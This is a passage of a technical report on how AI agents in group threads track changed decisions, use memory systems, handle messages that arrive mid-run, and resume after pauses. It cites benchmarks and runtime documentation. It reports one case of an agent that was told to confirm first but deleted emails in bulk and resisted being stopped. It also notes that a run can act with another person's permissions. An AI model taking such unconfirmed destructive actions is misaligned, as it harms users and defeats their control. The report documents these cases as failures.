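| The user is still thinking about the old value | 84.8% | 19.0% |
| The old value is no longer current | 25.5% | 0% |
| Neutral text | 17.0% | 2.8% |

Some of the answers in the first row may be reasonable readings, because a user who is still thinking about jazz might be going back to it. Similarly, Dana may have seen the new date but prefer the old one. To separate the effect of position from that of wording, the researchers moved a message that explicitly called the old value outdated. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 14.8% of the time when this message was far from the question and 36.7% of the time when it was near. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either case.

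A general instruction was less reliable than a label on the message itself. When the question explained that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates, GPT-4o gave the old value less often (8.8%, down from 19.0%), but Qwen2.5-7B gave it slightly more often (87.3%).

The North Hall agent's runtime could add a note to Dana's message before the model reads it: "Replies to Monday's plan. Ana moved the launch to 21 May on Tuesday at 11:00." The tests suggest that this would reduce errors in a small model without removing them, and that a stronger model may need it less. Deleting Dana's message would remove the repeated date, but also the sign that she hasn't agreed to 21 May. The runtime can also restate the current date and capacity just before it asks the model to act, though the model must still work out that 150 guests won't fit.

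## Reading a thread on joining it

A runtime can add a note to Dana's message only after something has worked out that she was answering Monday's plan. An agent that joins a thread late has to work out what each message is answering. It needs to know who said what, what the group has decided and what is still in dispute.

The runtime can supply the history in three ways. It can put the whole history in the model's context. It can search the history by keyword or by similarity of meaning, and supply only the excerpts that match the current request. Or it can use a memory system, which extracts facts from the messages, stores them as notes and retrieves the notes later.

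### Recall and use in 50 real group chats

*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on GroupAssistBench, a benchmark of 50 real Chinese group chats with 80,299 messages. The groups were planning trips, taking classes, sharing hobbies or running projects, and each already had an AI assistant that members could call on.

Of the 2,395 questions, 1,374 test recall of the history and have a fixed answer, such as which restaurant the group chose. The other 1,021 test use of the history through requests for help, such as drafting a plan or an announcement, where a good reply has to be consistent with facts from the history.

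A question may depend on one fact, several facts or conflicting facts, where a newer value has replaced an older one. In one chat, the members agree to meet at 7:30 on 1 May, then move their departure to 30 April to avoid the holiday rush. Later someone asks the assistant to post a reminder about tickets and costs, without mentioning that the date has changed.

The recall score is the share of reference facts that appear in the answer. For use, each request has its own list of criteria, and the score is

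$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j},$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ applies to the reply and 0 if not. The weight $w_j$ is positive for things the reply should contain and negative for errors. For example, a reply that earns 7 of 10 possible points but gives the old departure date, with a penalty of 2, scores 0.5. The researchers based the penalties on 97 complaints that group members had made to the assistant, 12 of them about replaced values. A model did the scoring. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of judgments, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, and its errors mostly lowered scores.

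The table shows results for one model, GPT-5.6-terra, with different forms of history. Of the six memory systems tested, EverMemOS did best on recall and MemoryOS did best on use.

| What the model received | Recall | Use | Use, one fact | Use, conflicting facts | Cost per question | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 0.570 | 0.431 | 0.505 | 0.303 | $0.109 | None |
| Excerpts, by keyword | 0.539 | 0.370 | 0.446 | 0.230 | $0.025 | None |
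| Excerpts, by meaning | 0.529 | 0.362 | 0.428 | 0.242 | $0.023 | $0.20 |
| MemoryOS notes | 0.513 | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0.168 | $0.014 | $569 |
| EverMemOS notes | 0.621 | 0.247 | 0.137 | 0.253 | $0.045 | $706 |

EverMemOS scored higher than the whole history on recall (0.621 to 0.570) but much lower on use (0.247 to 0.431). Its lead on recall is also weaker than it looks, because the recall score doesn't penalize extra material in an answer. On a second measure that does penalize unrequested facts, the whole history scored higher for single, multiple and conflicting facts. All four search methods in the study scored higher on use than any of the six memory systems.

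The use score fell from 0.505 on single facts to 0.303 on conflicting ones, even when the model had the whole history. A model given every message can still miss a change, and old values can distract it from the current one.

### Why recalled facts went unused

To find out why recalling facts did not always lead to using them, Hu, Zhang and colleagues took 497 facts that were each the direct answer to a recall question and also necessary for answering a request in the same group. Models given the whole history recalled the fact but left it out of their reply to the request in 11 to 16% of cases. With the six memory systems, the figure was 21 to 27%.

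For the memory systems, 36% of the unused facts never reached the model. These systems search their notes using the request, which often doesn't name the facts it depends on. For example, "Book the hall" doesn't mention capacity. When a question did name the facts, four of the six systems retrieved 84 to 100% of them.

The other 64% were in the model's input but not in its reply. Perhaps a seventh of these are scoring errors, because the judging model sometimes missed paraphrased facts. Models were more likely to use a fact when the request was clearly about the same matter. With memory systems, they used 51% of the available facts on requests written for the benchmark but only 30% on requests from group members. With the whole history, they used 71% and 58%. Refusals also lowered EverMemOS's results. The model declined to answer 25 of 60 sampled requests when it had EverMemOS's notes.

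The researchers tried a remedy for each problem. Relational Evidence Refinement groups the retrieved notes that concern the same people, events or decisions, shows which notes update or contradict others, and looks for missing evidence. Assistance Constraint Binding turns each relevant note into an explicit condition on the reply. It records whom the condition affects, what it covers, whether it still applies and the exact words that support it. Ordinary code checks that those words appear in the source. The table shows how much each remedy added to the use score.

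| Memory system | Original score | Refinement | Binding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverMemOS | 0.247 | +0.018 | +0.032 | +0.044 |
| xMemory | 0.203 | +0.022 | +0.039 | +0.046 |
| LightMem | 0.139 | +0.063 | +0.024 | +0.070 |

LightMem gained most from refinement because its main problem was missing evidence. Refinement raised EverMemOS's score even though fewer of the required messages remained in the input, so better arrangement probably helped more than extra evidence. With both remedies, EverMemOS scored about 0.29, still below plain keyword search at 0.370.

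### What notes lose in a group

A memory system can also lose information when it first turns a message into a note. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems and three search methods on workplace chats that GPT-5 wrote for simulated teams in four industries, with 30,000 messages in each. The chats included disagreements and reversed decisions. GPT-5 also answered the test questions.

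The best system, Hindsight, averaged 46.0%. Plain keyword search averaged 43.2%, ahead of the other four memory systems. On the 107 questions about updated decisions, HippoRAG scored highest, at 27.1%, but it answered only two more correctly than keyword search, which scored 25.2%.

These scores do not estimate how often an agent would be right in an ordinary chat. Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a baseline agent using retrieval had failed to answer, and rewrote the ones it got right to make them harder. This lowers all the scores, and probably hurts plain search most because plain search works most like the baseline. The memory systems were also at a disadvantage because they built their notes with GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than the one that answered the questions.

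The researchers name the loss of speakers as one cause. Memory systems designed for one user typically use a person's identity to separate one store from another, but don't treat it as part of what a message means. In one example, a compliance officer writes that Finance and Data Engineering must agree on formatting rules, and later asks, "Who do I need aligned on formatting rules?" Keyword search found the original message and gave the right answer. Mem0 had reduced messages to notes such as "Phase is Risk: Formatting Inconsistencies" that omitted the request, and the model incorrectly answered "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams". HippoRAG retrieved similar requests from two other people, and the model merged their lists into an overlong answer. Hindsight also rewrote the message, but its note kept the officer's name, the request and the two teams together, and the model answered correctly.

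The other cause is that many systems settle a conflict by replacing the older statement, even when two people hold different views. In the North Hall thread, such a system could replace Ana's 21 May with Dana's 14 May and leave no sign that they had written different dates. The researchers infer this problem from how the systems work and did not test it separately. Mem0 failed in the opposite way. It answered only 4.7% of the update questions because, they write, it added new statements beside obsolete ones without reconciling them.

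### Keeping the original messages

Systems that keep the original messages have since done better. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system named T-Mem scored 63.1% on GroupMemBench, compared with 49.3% for keyword search with the same answering model.

T-Mem starts with a keyword search. When several results on one topic fall close together in time, it also looks through the messages up to 12 hours before and after them, because a correction may share few words with the question. This raised the share of needed messages it found from 56.6% to 72.8%. T-Mem then links each message to an earlier one that it updates or supports. Given the same messages, models scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher with these links than with a plain chronological list. Updates remained hard, with 39 to 45% correct depending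 on the model.

*SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the messages and also stores notes about them. Each note records separately who said something and whom it concerns. "Alice believes that Bob has agreed" is a statement by Alice about Bob, and does not show that Bob agreed. When a value changes, the system keeps the old note and links it to a new one. Removing either the messages or the notes lowered accuracy on three group-chat benchmarks. On GroupMemBench, the system beat simple keyword search with one model (47.9% to 44.6%) but lost to it with another (42.7% to 46.2%).

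The best choice also depends on how well the model handles long input. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated projects of about a million tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.6% with the whole history and at most 59.3% with a memory system. GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model, scored 37.4% with the whole history and 42.6% with the best memory system. With the whole history, even Gemini correctly answered only 27% of questions whose evidence was scattered across several groups, compared with 88% when it received only the relevant passages.

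An agent with a strong model should therefore read the whole thread if it fits in the context. For a longer thread, it can search and then read the messages around each result. Notes from a memory system can help it find messages, but it should read the original messages before relying on the notes.

### Slack's advice against refetching threads

Reading the whole thread seems to conflict with Slack's advice to fetch full threads sparingly and keep a compact record instead of refetching them. This record also lists artifacts, such as summaries the agent has written, and links to sources.

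Slack is right about cost. In GroupAssistBench, sending the whole history cost about four times as much per question as keyword search, and an agent that resends it at every step adds that cost each time. But building a structured record also costs money. EverMemOS would become cheaper than sending the whole history only after 11,138 questions, or about 220 per group, whereas the benchmark had about 48 per group.

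Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a multi-agent system that relies on such records to investigate security alerts. One investigation can take hundreds of model requests. The agents pass no message history from one run to the next. Instead, the lead agent keeps a journal of short entries, each marked as a decision, observation, finding, question, action or hypothesis. Another agent checks findings against the original evidence. Of 170,000 findings, it rated about 26% as less than plausible. Slack doesn't compare these agents with ones that had the full history, but the ratings suggest that an agent's notes need to be linked to their evidence and checked.

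The benchmark results give reason for caution about accuracy. A record can leave out who said something, that people disagreed, or a fact that nobody thought important at the time. The sample record in Slack's documentation lists decisions but has no fields for who made each one or whether it still stands, though a developer can add them.

The two positions conflict less when an agent first joins a thread, because it has no record yet and so is not refetching anything. The histories in GroupAssistBench average about 98,000 tokens because they cover whole group chats, while the North Hall thread has seven messages. The agent can read the full thread once, build its record from it, and then work from the record and new messages, including after a pause. Before an important step, it should reopen the messages the step depends on.

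### A procedure for joining a thread

These steps combine methods from the studies, though none of the studies tested the whole procedure.

1. Fetch every message in the thread with its author, time, reply link and any edit mark, and number the messages. If the thread is too long, search it and read the messages around each result.
2. List the facts that the task depends on before searching for them. To book a hall, the agent needs the date, venue, capacity, number of guests, cost and approval, even if the request mentions only the hall.
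3. For each fact, collect every message that gives a value. Note who wrote it, whom it concerns and which earlier message it answers.
4. Decide what each later message does to the earlier value. It may change it, correct it, object to it, repeat it or concern something else.
5. Record the current value with its source, and keep old values as separate rows. Have ordinary code check that any quoted words appear in the source message.
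6. Compare the rows with each other, and ask the group about any that conflict or lack an answer.

### The state table for North Hall

Suppose a second agent takes over the North Hall thread at 9:05 on Wednesday. It numbers the messages from 1 (Chen's first figure) to 7 (Ben's approval) and gives each row one of five statuses.

An item is "proposed" until the person who has to accept it does so. It is "agreed" once the person entitled to decide has decided. A fact is "agreed" when its author stands by it and nobody contests it. "Superseded" and "retracted" mark old values. An item is "disputed" when it conflicts with another message that still stands, even if nobody in the thread has noticed.

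| Item | Current value | Who set it | When | Source message | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch date | 21 May | Ana | Tue 11:00 | 5 | Agreed |
| Earlier launch date | 14 May (no longer current) | Ana | Mon 9:05 | 2 | Superseded by 5 |
| Guests | 150 | Ana | Mon 9:05 | 2 | Agreed |
| Capacity of North Hall | 120 | Chen | Tue 10:00 | 4 | Agreed |
| Earlier capacity figure | 200 (never correct) | Chen | Mon 9:00 | 1 | Retracted by 4 |
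| Venue | North Hall | Ana | Mon 9:05 | 2 | Disputed: too small according to 4 |
| Cost approval for 21 May | Unclear; "Approved" names no date | Ben | Wed 9:00 | 7 | Proposed |
| Dana's attendance on 21 May | Unknown; she accepted 14 May | Dana | Tue 11:20 | 6 | Proposed |
| Invitations | First agent will send them on Wednesday at noon | First agent | Mon 9:10 | 3 | Disputed: promised for the old date |

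The table needs rows for guests and capacity, even though the request was only to book the hall, because the venue's status depends on whether the guests fit. The "who set it" column also helps keep the agent from treating a second-hand report as approval. If Dana had written "Ben is happy with the cost", the agent would need to record that as Dana's report and still wait for Ben.

### The latest mention and the latest decision

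The agent should keep 21 May as the launch date because it is the latest decision, even though Dana mentioned 14 May afterwards. Ana is organising the launch and her message changed its date, whereas Dana only said when she is free and didn't propose moving the launch back. If Dana had written "I can't do 21 May, can we keep the 14th?", she would have been objecting, and the agent should have marked the date as disputed until Ana answered.

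A message that seems to update an earlier one often doesn't. Hu, Zhang and colleagues searched their chats for newer values that seemed to replace older ones and found 595 candidate pairs, but accepted only 338 as real updates. The two values might concern different things, such as a lodging budget and a ticket price, or say the same thing in different words. Timestamps aren't enough to identify real updates either. Hu, Chen and colleagues asked models how long tasks had lasted and gave them only the relevant passages, which included people announcing too early that a task was complete. The best model answered 60% of the questions correctly.

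A real decision can also be reversed later. Guo, Tao and colleagues added messages to GroupMemBench in which people changed a decision and then restored the original one. T-Mem's accuracy on update questions fell from 47.7% to 38.3% when the average number of added messages rose from two to three. A search that finds the change but misses the reversal gives the model an outdated decision. If Ana had answered Dana at 11:30 with "OK, let's stay with 14 May", the old date would be current again. Before relying on 21 May, the agent should check everything Ana wrote after she announced that date.

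## Handling messages that arrive while the agent is working

An agent that has read the whole thread is up to date only until someone writes again. If Ana writes while the agent is sending emails or waiting for a booking site, the runtime handles her message before the model can respond to it. The runtime can refuse the message, hold it until the run ends, pass it to the model partway through, or stop the run. The choice determines how long the agent keeps using old information.

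### Four policies in LangSmith

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, calls it "double texting" when a second message arrives before the agent has finished with the first. Its hosting service, LangSmith Deployment, offers developers four policies for handling it.

The reject strategy refuses any new message while a run is in progress. The model never gets that message unless someone sends it again or a later run rereads the thread. The enqueue strategy holds the message until the current run finishes, then starts a new run with it.

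Interrupt halts the run, keeps the progress made so far and adds the new message to it. LangChain warns developers that they may have to handle or remove tool calls that had started but not finished when the run was halted. Removing a call from the record doesn't cancel it elsewhere, so a mail server that has already accepted an email will still deliver it.

Rollback also halts the run, but then deletes it along with the message that started it. In LangChain's *Rollback Concurrent*, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, then asks about New York before the first answer arrives. Afterwards the thread contains only the New York question and its answer, and the first run is gone from the database. Deleting the run is harmless in this example because looking up the weather changes nothing.

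### Steering, and three other modes in OpenClaw

OpenClaw can also steer a run in progress by putting a new message into it. Steering became the default in a version released on 29 April 2026, according to realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026), a set of third-party release notes. Those notes mention only one delivery point, before the next call to the model. By November 2026, OpenClaw also checked for messages between tool calls, which matters when one model response contains many tool calls.

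According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, when tool calls run one after another, OpenClaw starts the first without checking for new messages, then checks before each later call. If it finds one, it skips the calls that haven't started. The model receives a notice for each skipped call, followed by the new message, and can request the calls again if they still make sense. When tool calls run in parallel, OpenClaw starts them all and skips none. Ordinary steering never stops a call that is already running, although a "Send now" link in OpenClaw's own interface can interrupt some tools.

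The other modes are followup, collect and interrupt. Followup gives each waiting message its own turn after the run. Collect combines compatible messages into one turn but keeps messages from Discord and Telegram separate. Interrupt aborts the run and starts on the newest message.

Waiting messages can also get lost or shortened. As of November 2026, OpenClaw's *Command queue* gives a default limit of 20 queued messages per session. Above that limit, OpenClaw replaces the oldest messages with short summaries, so in a busy thread a correction might reach the model without its details. After a crash, OpenClaw keeps queued messages on disk but doesn't act on them.

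| Policy | When the model gets the message | Tool calls under way | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject (LangSmith) | Never, unless someone resends it or a later run rereads the thread | Finish | The message |
| Enqueue (LangSmith), followup (OpenClaw) | After the run | Finish | The chance to change the run |
| Collect (OpenClaw) | After the run, together with other messages if compatible | Finish | The chance to change the run |
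| Steer (OpenClaw) | Before the next model call | Running calls finish; OpenClaw skips later sequential calls but no parallel ones | The skipped calls, until the model requests them again |
| Interrupt (both) | As soon as the run has stopped | May stop halfway | Certainty about whether the last call took effect; in OpenClaw, also the rest of the run |
| Rollback (LangSmith) | As soon as the run has stopped | May stop halfway | All record of the run, including the request that started it |

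Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes a coding agent that uses new messages to steer its current run by default but lets the user queue them instead. The user can edit, delete or reorder queued messages, or move one into the current run.

An agent may not stop when someone asks it to. In February, Willison (2026) reproduced a post by an OpenClaw user who had told the agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete emails in bulk. The user couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. According to OpenClaw's November documentation, a written request to stop, whether queued or steered, doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. An authorized stop command takes a separate route and reports what happened. People in a thread therefore need to know the command, because typing "wait!" may only add another message to the queue.

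### The date changes after 60 invitations

Suppose the hall is large enough and the launch is still on 14 May when the agent starts sending invitations on Wednesday at noon. It has 150 to send, one per tool call. Ana moves the launch to 21 May just after the agent sends the 60th.

| Policy | Invitations with the wrong date | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 150 | Nothing, until it hears about the change some other way |
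| Enqueue, followup or collect | 150 | Sends 150 corrections |
| Steer | 60 | Sends 60 corrections and 90 invitations for 21 May |
| Interrupt | 60 or 61 | Finds out whether the 61st went out, then does the same as with steering |
| Rollback | 60 or 61 | Has no record that it sent any |

Steering needs 210 emails in total, compared with 300 under queueing, and 90 guests never receive the wrong date. These numbers assume that the model responds correctly once it has the message. If the next call is already running when Ana writes, steering can leave 61 invitations with the wrong date.

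Rollback stops the mailing just as early, but it also deletes the model's record of the invitations already sent. If the request to invite 150 people is still in the model's context, the model may send all 150 invitations for 21 May. Sixty guests then have two invitations with different dates and no explanation. If the request was part of the deleted run, the model may have no record that any invitations need to be sent. A developer who uses rollback should keep a list of sent emails outside the run, or have the agent check the mail account before it sends anything.

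How the agent divides up the work matters as much as the policy. Suppose it sends $n$ invitations in batches of $b$, the runtime can't stop a batch once it has started, and the change arrives after $s$ invitations. The number of wrong invitations under steering is then

$$w = \min\left(n,\; b\left\lceil \frac{s}{b} \right\rceil\right).$$

With $n = 150$ and $s = 60$, batches of 25 result in 75 wrong invitations and batches of 50 result in 100. If all 150 go out in one call or one parallel batch, steering comes too late and does no better than queueing. Sending them one at a time doesn't require 150 model calls, because a model can request many tool calls in one response and OpenClaw checks for messages between those tool calls.

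### Whose message may redirect the run

LangChain's account of double texting describes a single user sending two messages. In a group thread, the second message may come from someone who did not start the run, so the runtime must determine whether that person may redirect the run and whose permissions apply.

As of November 2026, OpenClaw by default lets other people in the same conversation steer a run. If Alice starts it and Bob's message joins it, the run keeps Alice's identity and permissions. OpenClaw acknowledges that Bob can therefore influence actions that use permissions he doesn't have. Bob remains the author of his message, but OpenClaw doesn't attribute later actions to individual messages. In the North Hall thread, Ana might be allowed to charge the company's card while Dana is not. If Dana wrote "book the caterer too" during Ana's run and the model complied, the payment would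 go through with Ana's permissions.

Dana couldn't, however, answer a question the agent had asked Ana or give an approval on Ana's behalf. A sender OpenClaw can't identify can't use any of the run's permissions.

If an administrator turns off collaborative steering, another person's message waits and then starts a separate run with that person's own permissions. This makes payments safer but delays corrections. If Ben had started the mailing, the agent would send the other 90 invitations before reading Ana's new date. OpenClaw also doesn't notify her that her message is queued, so she might assume the agent had read it. Under a stricter setting, OpenClaw rejects the message and notifies the sender.

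OpenClaw checks whether Dana may take part in the conversation and which tools the run may use, but not whether she has the authority to change the launch date. Her "14 May works for me" can enter the run the same way as Ana's announcement. The model can tell the two apart by using the state table, which records that Ana set the date.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, when several messages arrive during one tool call, steering keeps them in order and gives the model either all of them at once or one per model request, depending on the runtime's settings. Suppose four people write while an invitation is going out. Dana says that 14 May works, Ben asks about the total cost, Chen posts a floor plan, and Ana moves the launch. If the model receives these messages one at a time, it may send more invitations before it receives Ana's.

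Under followup, all four messages wait for the mailing to finish. Collect also waits, but it combines messages only if they share the same authorization, so messages from four people may stay separate. Interrupt would abort the mailing to handle the first message, then start again for each newer one. That happens to work here because Ana wrote last. If Dana had written last, the agent would have stopped work on the new date to handle a remark about the old one.

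### How well models adapt once they have the message

Delivering a message promptly helps only if the model then changes what it does. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as a flawed request and a later message that fixed it by adding a missing detail, revising a wrong one or retracting an unnecessary one. The researchers recorded how an agent handled the flawed request alone, then replayed the first 60% of its actions and inserted the message.

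The percentages below, calculated from the paper's counts, show how many tasks each model completed with the message and, in brackets, without it.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
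| Qwen3-235B | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

Every model used the messages, but even the best failed nearly half the tasks. Retractions made the smallest difference, partly because many agents succeeded while still following the unnecessary detail that the message retracted. Success rose quickly over the first ten actions after the message and then levelled off. For example, Opus had completed about 50% of the addition tasks after ten actions and 55% after thirty.

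The added details hardly changed the number of actions, but they made models write more. Opus produced 8% more text on average and Haiku 44% more. The largest increases were usually in tasks that the model failed with or without the message.

One failure resembles the invitation problem. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when the user told it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, even though it could acknowledge the message, and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated both times before answering.

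Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived and concluded that large models handle late messages well while smaller ones do worse. Opus scored 47% when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. The evidence on smaller models is weaker because the results printed for Haiku match DeepSeek's exactly at three of the four positions, which suggests a copying error.

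InterruptBench has other limits as a guide to group threads. Its messages all come from one user and are designed never to invalidate work already done, whereas Ana's new date makes 60 sent invitations wrong. It also compares agents that got the message with agents that never did, so it shows that late information is better than none, but not how much worse it is than having the full request from the start.

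Newer models have less trouble choosing the current value when they have the full history, as Guo and colleagues found with venue bookings, but they still struggle when information arrives in the middle of a task. In *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a main agent works on a task while subagents do parts of it and report back. Some reports overturn earlier work, and others are outdated or repeat what the main agent already has. In one task, an old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement to buy for $42, and the agent should leave the agreement unchanged.

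Zeng and colleagues gave half the marks for the response and half for the result. A good response changes the work that the report affects, keeps work that is still valid, avoids forbidden actions and repeats any necessary checks. Nine agents, including ones based on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, scored between 19 and 45 out of 100. They did worst, averaging 8.6, on duplicate reports, where much of the job is to avoid repeating work.

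All nine agents also completed fewer tasks when reports arrived one by one during the work (26.0% on average) than when they arrived together at the end (29.7%). Steering can therefore reduce how many tasks an agent completes, since each new message can distract it from work that was going well. However, the difference is small, and the reports came from subagents, not people. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plans after every report raised their response scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

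Steering can't help with a change that nobody announces. *SWE-Touch* (Vaughan, 2026) tested nine frontier models as agents while users edited the code they were working on. The models' success rates fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

### When things change while the model is thinking

A steered message normally waits until the model has finished its current response, which can take minutes if the model reasons at length. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a simulated phone with twelve apps, where the clock keeps running while the model generates its response. New notifications enter the model's context just before each model call, much as steered messages do.

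Gaia2's Adaptability tasks require the agent to change its plan. In one, the agent arranges for the user to view a property with a friend, Kaida, and must update the calendar if she replies with another property or time. The Time tasks have deadlines. In one, the agent must message colleagues to ask who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes.

| Model | Adaptability | Time |
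|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | 42.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 38.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.5% | 7.3% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 better at adapting but worse at meeting deadlines. When Froger and colleagues removed the delay caused by thinking, GPT-5's Time score at high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of the tasks but was too slow, and it failed the rest even without the delay.

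These models date from 2025, as do all the entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* as of June 2026. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores on a subset of 128 tasks. Working alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 37.5% on Adaptability and 28.1% on Time, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 28.1% and 25.0%. Both models are built for speed, and their Time scores are about three times the best of 2025. Their Adaptability scores are no higher than those of the best older models. These comparisons are rough because the subset has only 32 tasks of each kind.

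Feng and colleagues also tested ways of organizing several agents. AutoAgents, which fixes its plan before starting, scored 0% on Adaptability with all three models they tried. Their own system lets a subagent pause and ask the lead agent for new instructions, which raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's Adaptability score to 46.9% but left its Time score unchanged. Having the lead agent review the plan every few steps also improved Adaptability, but could disrupt the work and lower overall success.

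### Taking in messages while reasoning

Another approach lets the model receive a message while it is reasoning. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) does this with existing Qwen models and no extra training. A language model stores the results of processing earlier text so that it can reuse them for each new word. The paper's software, AsyncLLM, keeps these results in separate blocks and runs several streams of the same model at once. Each stream writes to its own block and can read the others. One stream can therefore reason about a task while another handles new input, and the first can use that input without starting again.

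In one test, models started 500 maths problems with a detail missing and received it partway through. In another, a corrected image replaced a misleading one in 513 visual problems. The models could use both kinds of update, but accuracy fell when the update came later. Some image corrections arrived after the models had answered.

A third test had the model watch system logs for faults such as memory leaks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B normally read the whole log before answering and got 21 of 34 cases right. With AsyncLLM it got 19 right, after seeing about 55% of the log on average and with less than half as many processing steps. Without an instruction to ignore unrelated problems, though, it spent so long on them that it fell behind the incoming log, and its accuracy dropped below 10%.

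A model that receives an update while reasoning may not use it well. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) changed maths and coding problems while models were working on them. About 80% of the resulting errors came from what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model fails to check and use the new information.

It is also unclear whether agents that think continuously give better answers. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) compared them with ordinary agents in scripted conversations. One judge found that continuous thinking improved every model's answers, but an independent judge found that it made them worse for every model, based on the same transcripts. The maths and log tests are less vulnerable to such disagreement because their answers are either right or wrong.

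Faster reading probably helps most in live chat, where people write every few seconds. In an email chain, where replies take hours, a few minutes of thinking matters much less. AsyncLLM also needs access to the model's stored results, which providers of closed models don't normally give to developers. Yakushev and colleagues warn that an agent that thinks and acts at the same time may take a harmful action before its slower reasoning can prevent it.

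### Choosing a policy

The right policy depends on what the message does and whether the agent can undo its next action. No study has tested the following rule as a whole, but it fits the test results and the runtimes' documented behaviour.

| Message | If the next action is easy to undo | If the next action is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| An order to stop, from someone entitled to give it | Use the stop command | Use the stop command, then check which calls took effect |
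| A change or correction to something the run depends on | Steer | Hold further actions, steer, and check what has already gone out |
| A request from another person that needs the first person's permissions | Queue it under the sender's own permissions | Ask the person who started the run |
| A separate request | Queue | Queue |
| Thanks, remarks and repeated messages | Collect | Collect |

A runtime has to decide how to handle a new message before the model has read it. The runtime can recognise a stop command, but it can't easily tell a casual remark from a change of date. A small, fast model could sort the messages first, though it would sometimes be wrong.

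Steering a remark that could have waited uses one extra model call and may briefly distract the agent. Queueing Ana's change does much more harm, because 90 more people are sent the wrong date. The agent should therefore steer when it can't tell what type of message it has received and is doing something it can't undo. While it is only drafting, queueing is a reasonable default, as long as it reads the queue before sending the draft.

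Rejecting new messages suits a form or a private chat, where the sender sees the refusal and can try again, but not a group thread, where people assume that everyone reads what they write. Rollback is safe only while the run has changed nothing outside its own record, so the runtime should disable it once the agent has sent the first invitation.

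## Resuming after a pause

New messages cannot steer an agent while it is paused, because it isn't running. Even a perfectly restored checkpoint contains only what the agent knew about the thread when the pause began, and people may have changed the plan since.

### What a checkpoint brings back

In the Google tutorial by Saboo and Dong, the onboarding agent's saved state has three main fields: the current step, the new employee's details, and the events the agent is waiting for. The runtime copies all three into the model's instructions every time the agent runs.

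Copying the saved details into the model's instructions helps it keep its place but also presents old details as current. The handler doesn't recheck the start date, so if that has moved from 1 June to 8 June, the model still gets 1 June, alongside an instruction to stay grounded in its current state. The tutorial's tests would not reveal this problem because none of them changes a detail during a wait. One simulates a 48-hour wait for a laptop and checks that the agent continues with the original details.

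Some runtimes even lose the message that wakes the agent. Bozeman's *AI agent runner resume state* reports such a bug in an AI module for Drupal, a system for running websites. The module restored the agent's saved history without adding the user's new message, and could rerun old tools. The proposed fix adds the message only if every tool call in the saved history has a result. If a call is still pending, the agent runs it first, because model interfaces expect each call to be followed by its result. In the North Hall thread, a pending booking would therefore go through before the model read Tuesday's messages. The runtime could instead give the pending call a result such as "not run, because the thread has changed", much as OpenClaw does for calls it skips when steering.

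A saved state may be a bad place to resume even when it is complete. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe a document with two checkpoints, an older one holding an approved version and a newer one holding an edit that failed a check. A runtime that always loads the newest checkpoint resumes from the failed edit. In their file tests, an agent could start from a rejected version, repair it and finish with a valid document, so the bad starting point wasn't visible in the final result. They argue that a runtime should check whether current evidence still supports a checkpoint, and then whether the next action is allowed from there.

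The North Hall agent has only Monday's checkpoint. It can use the checkpoint as a record of its own actions, which shows that it made two promises and has not booked anything or invited anyone. It should not rely on the checkpoint for the date, the capacity or the number of guests.

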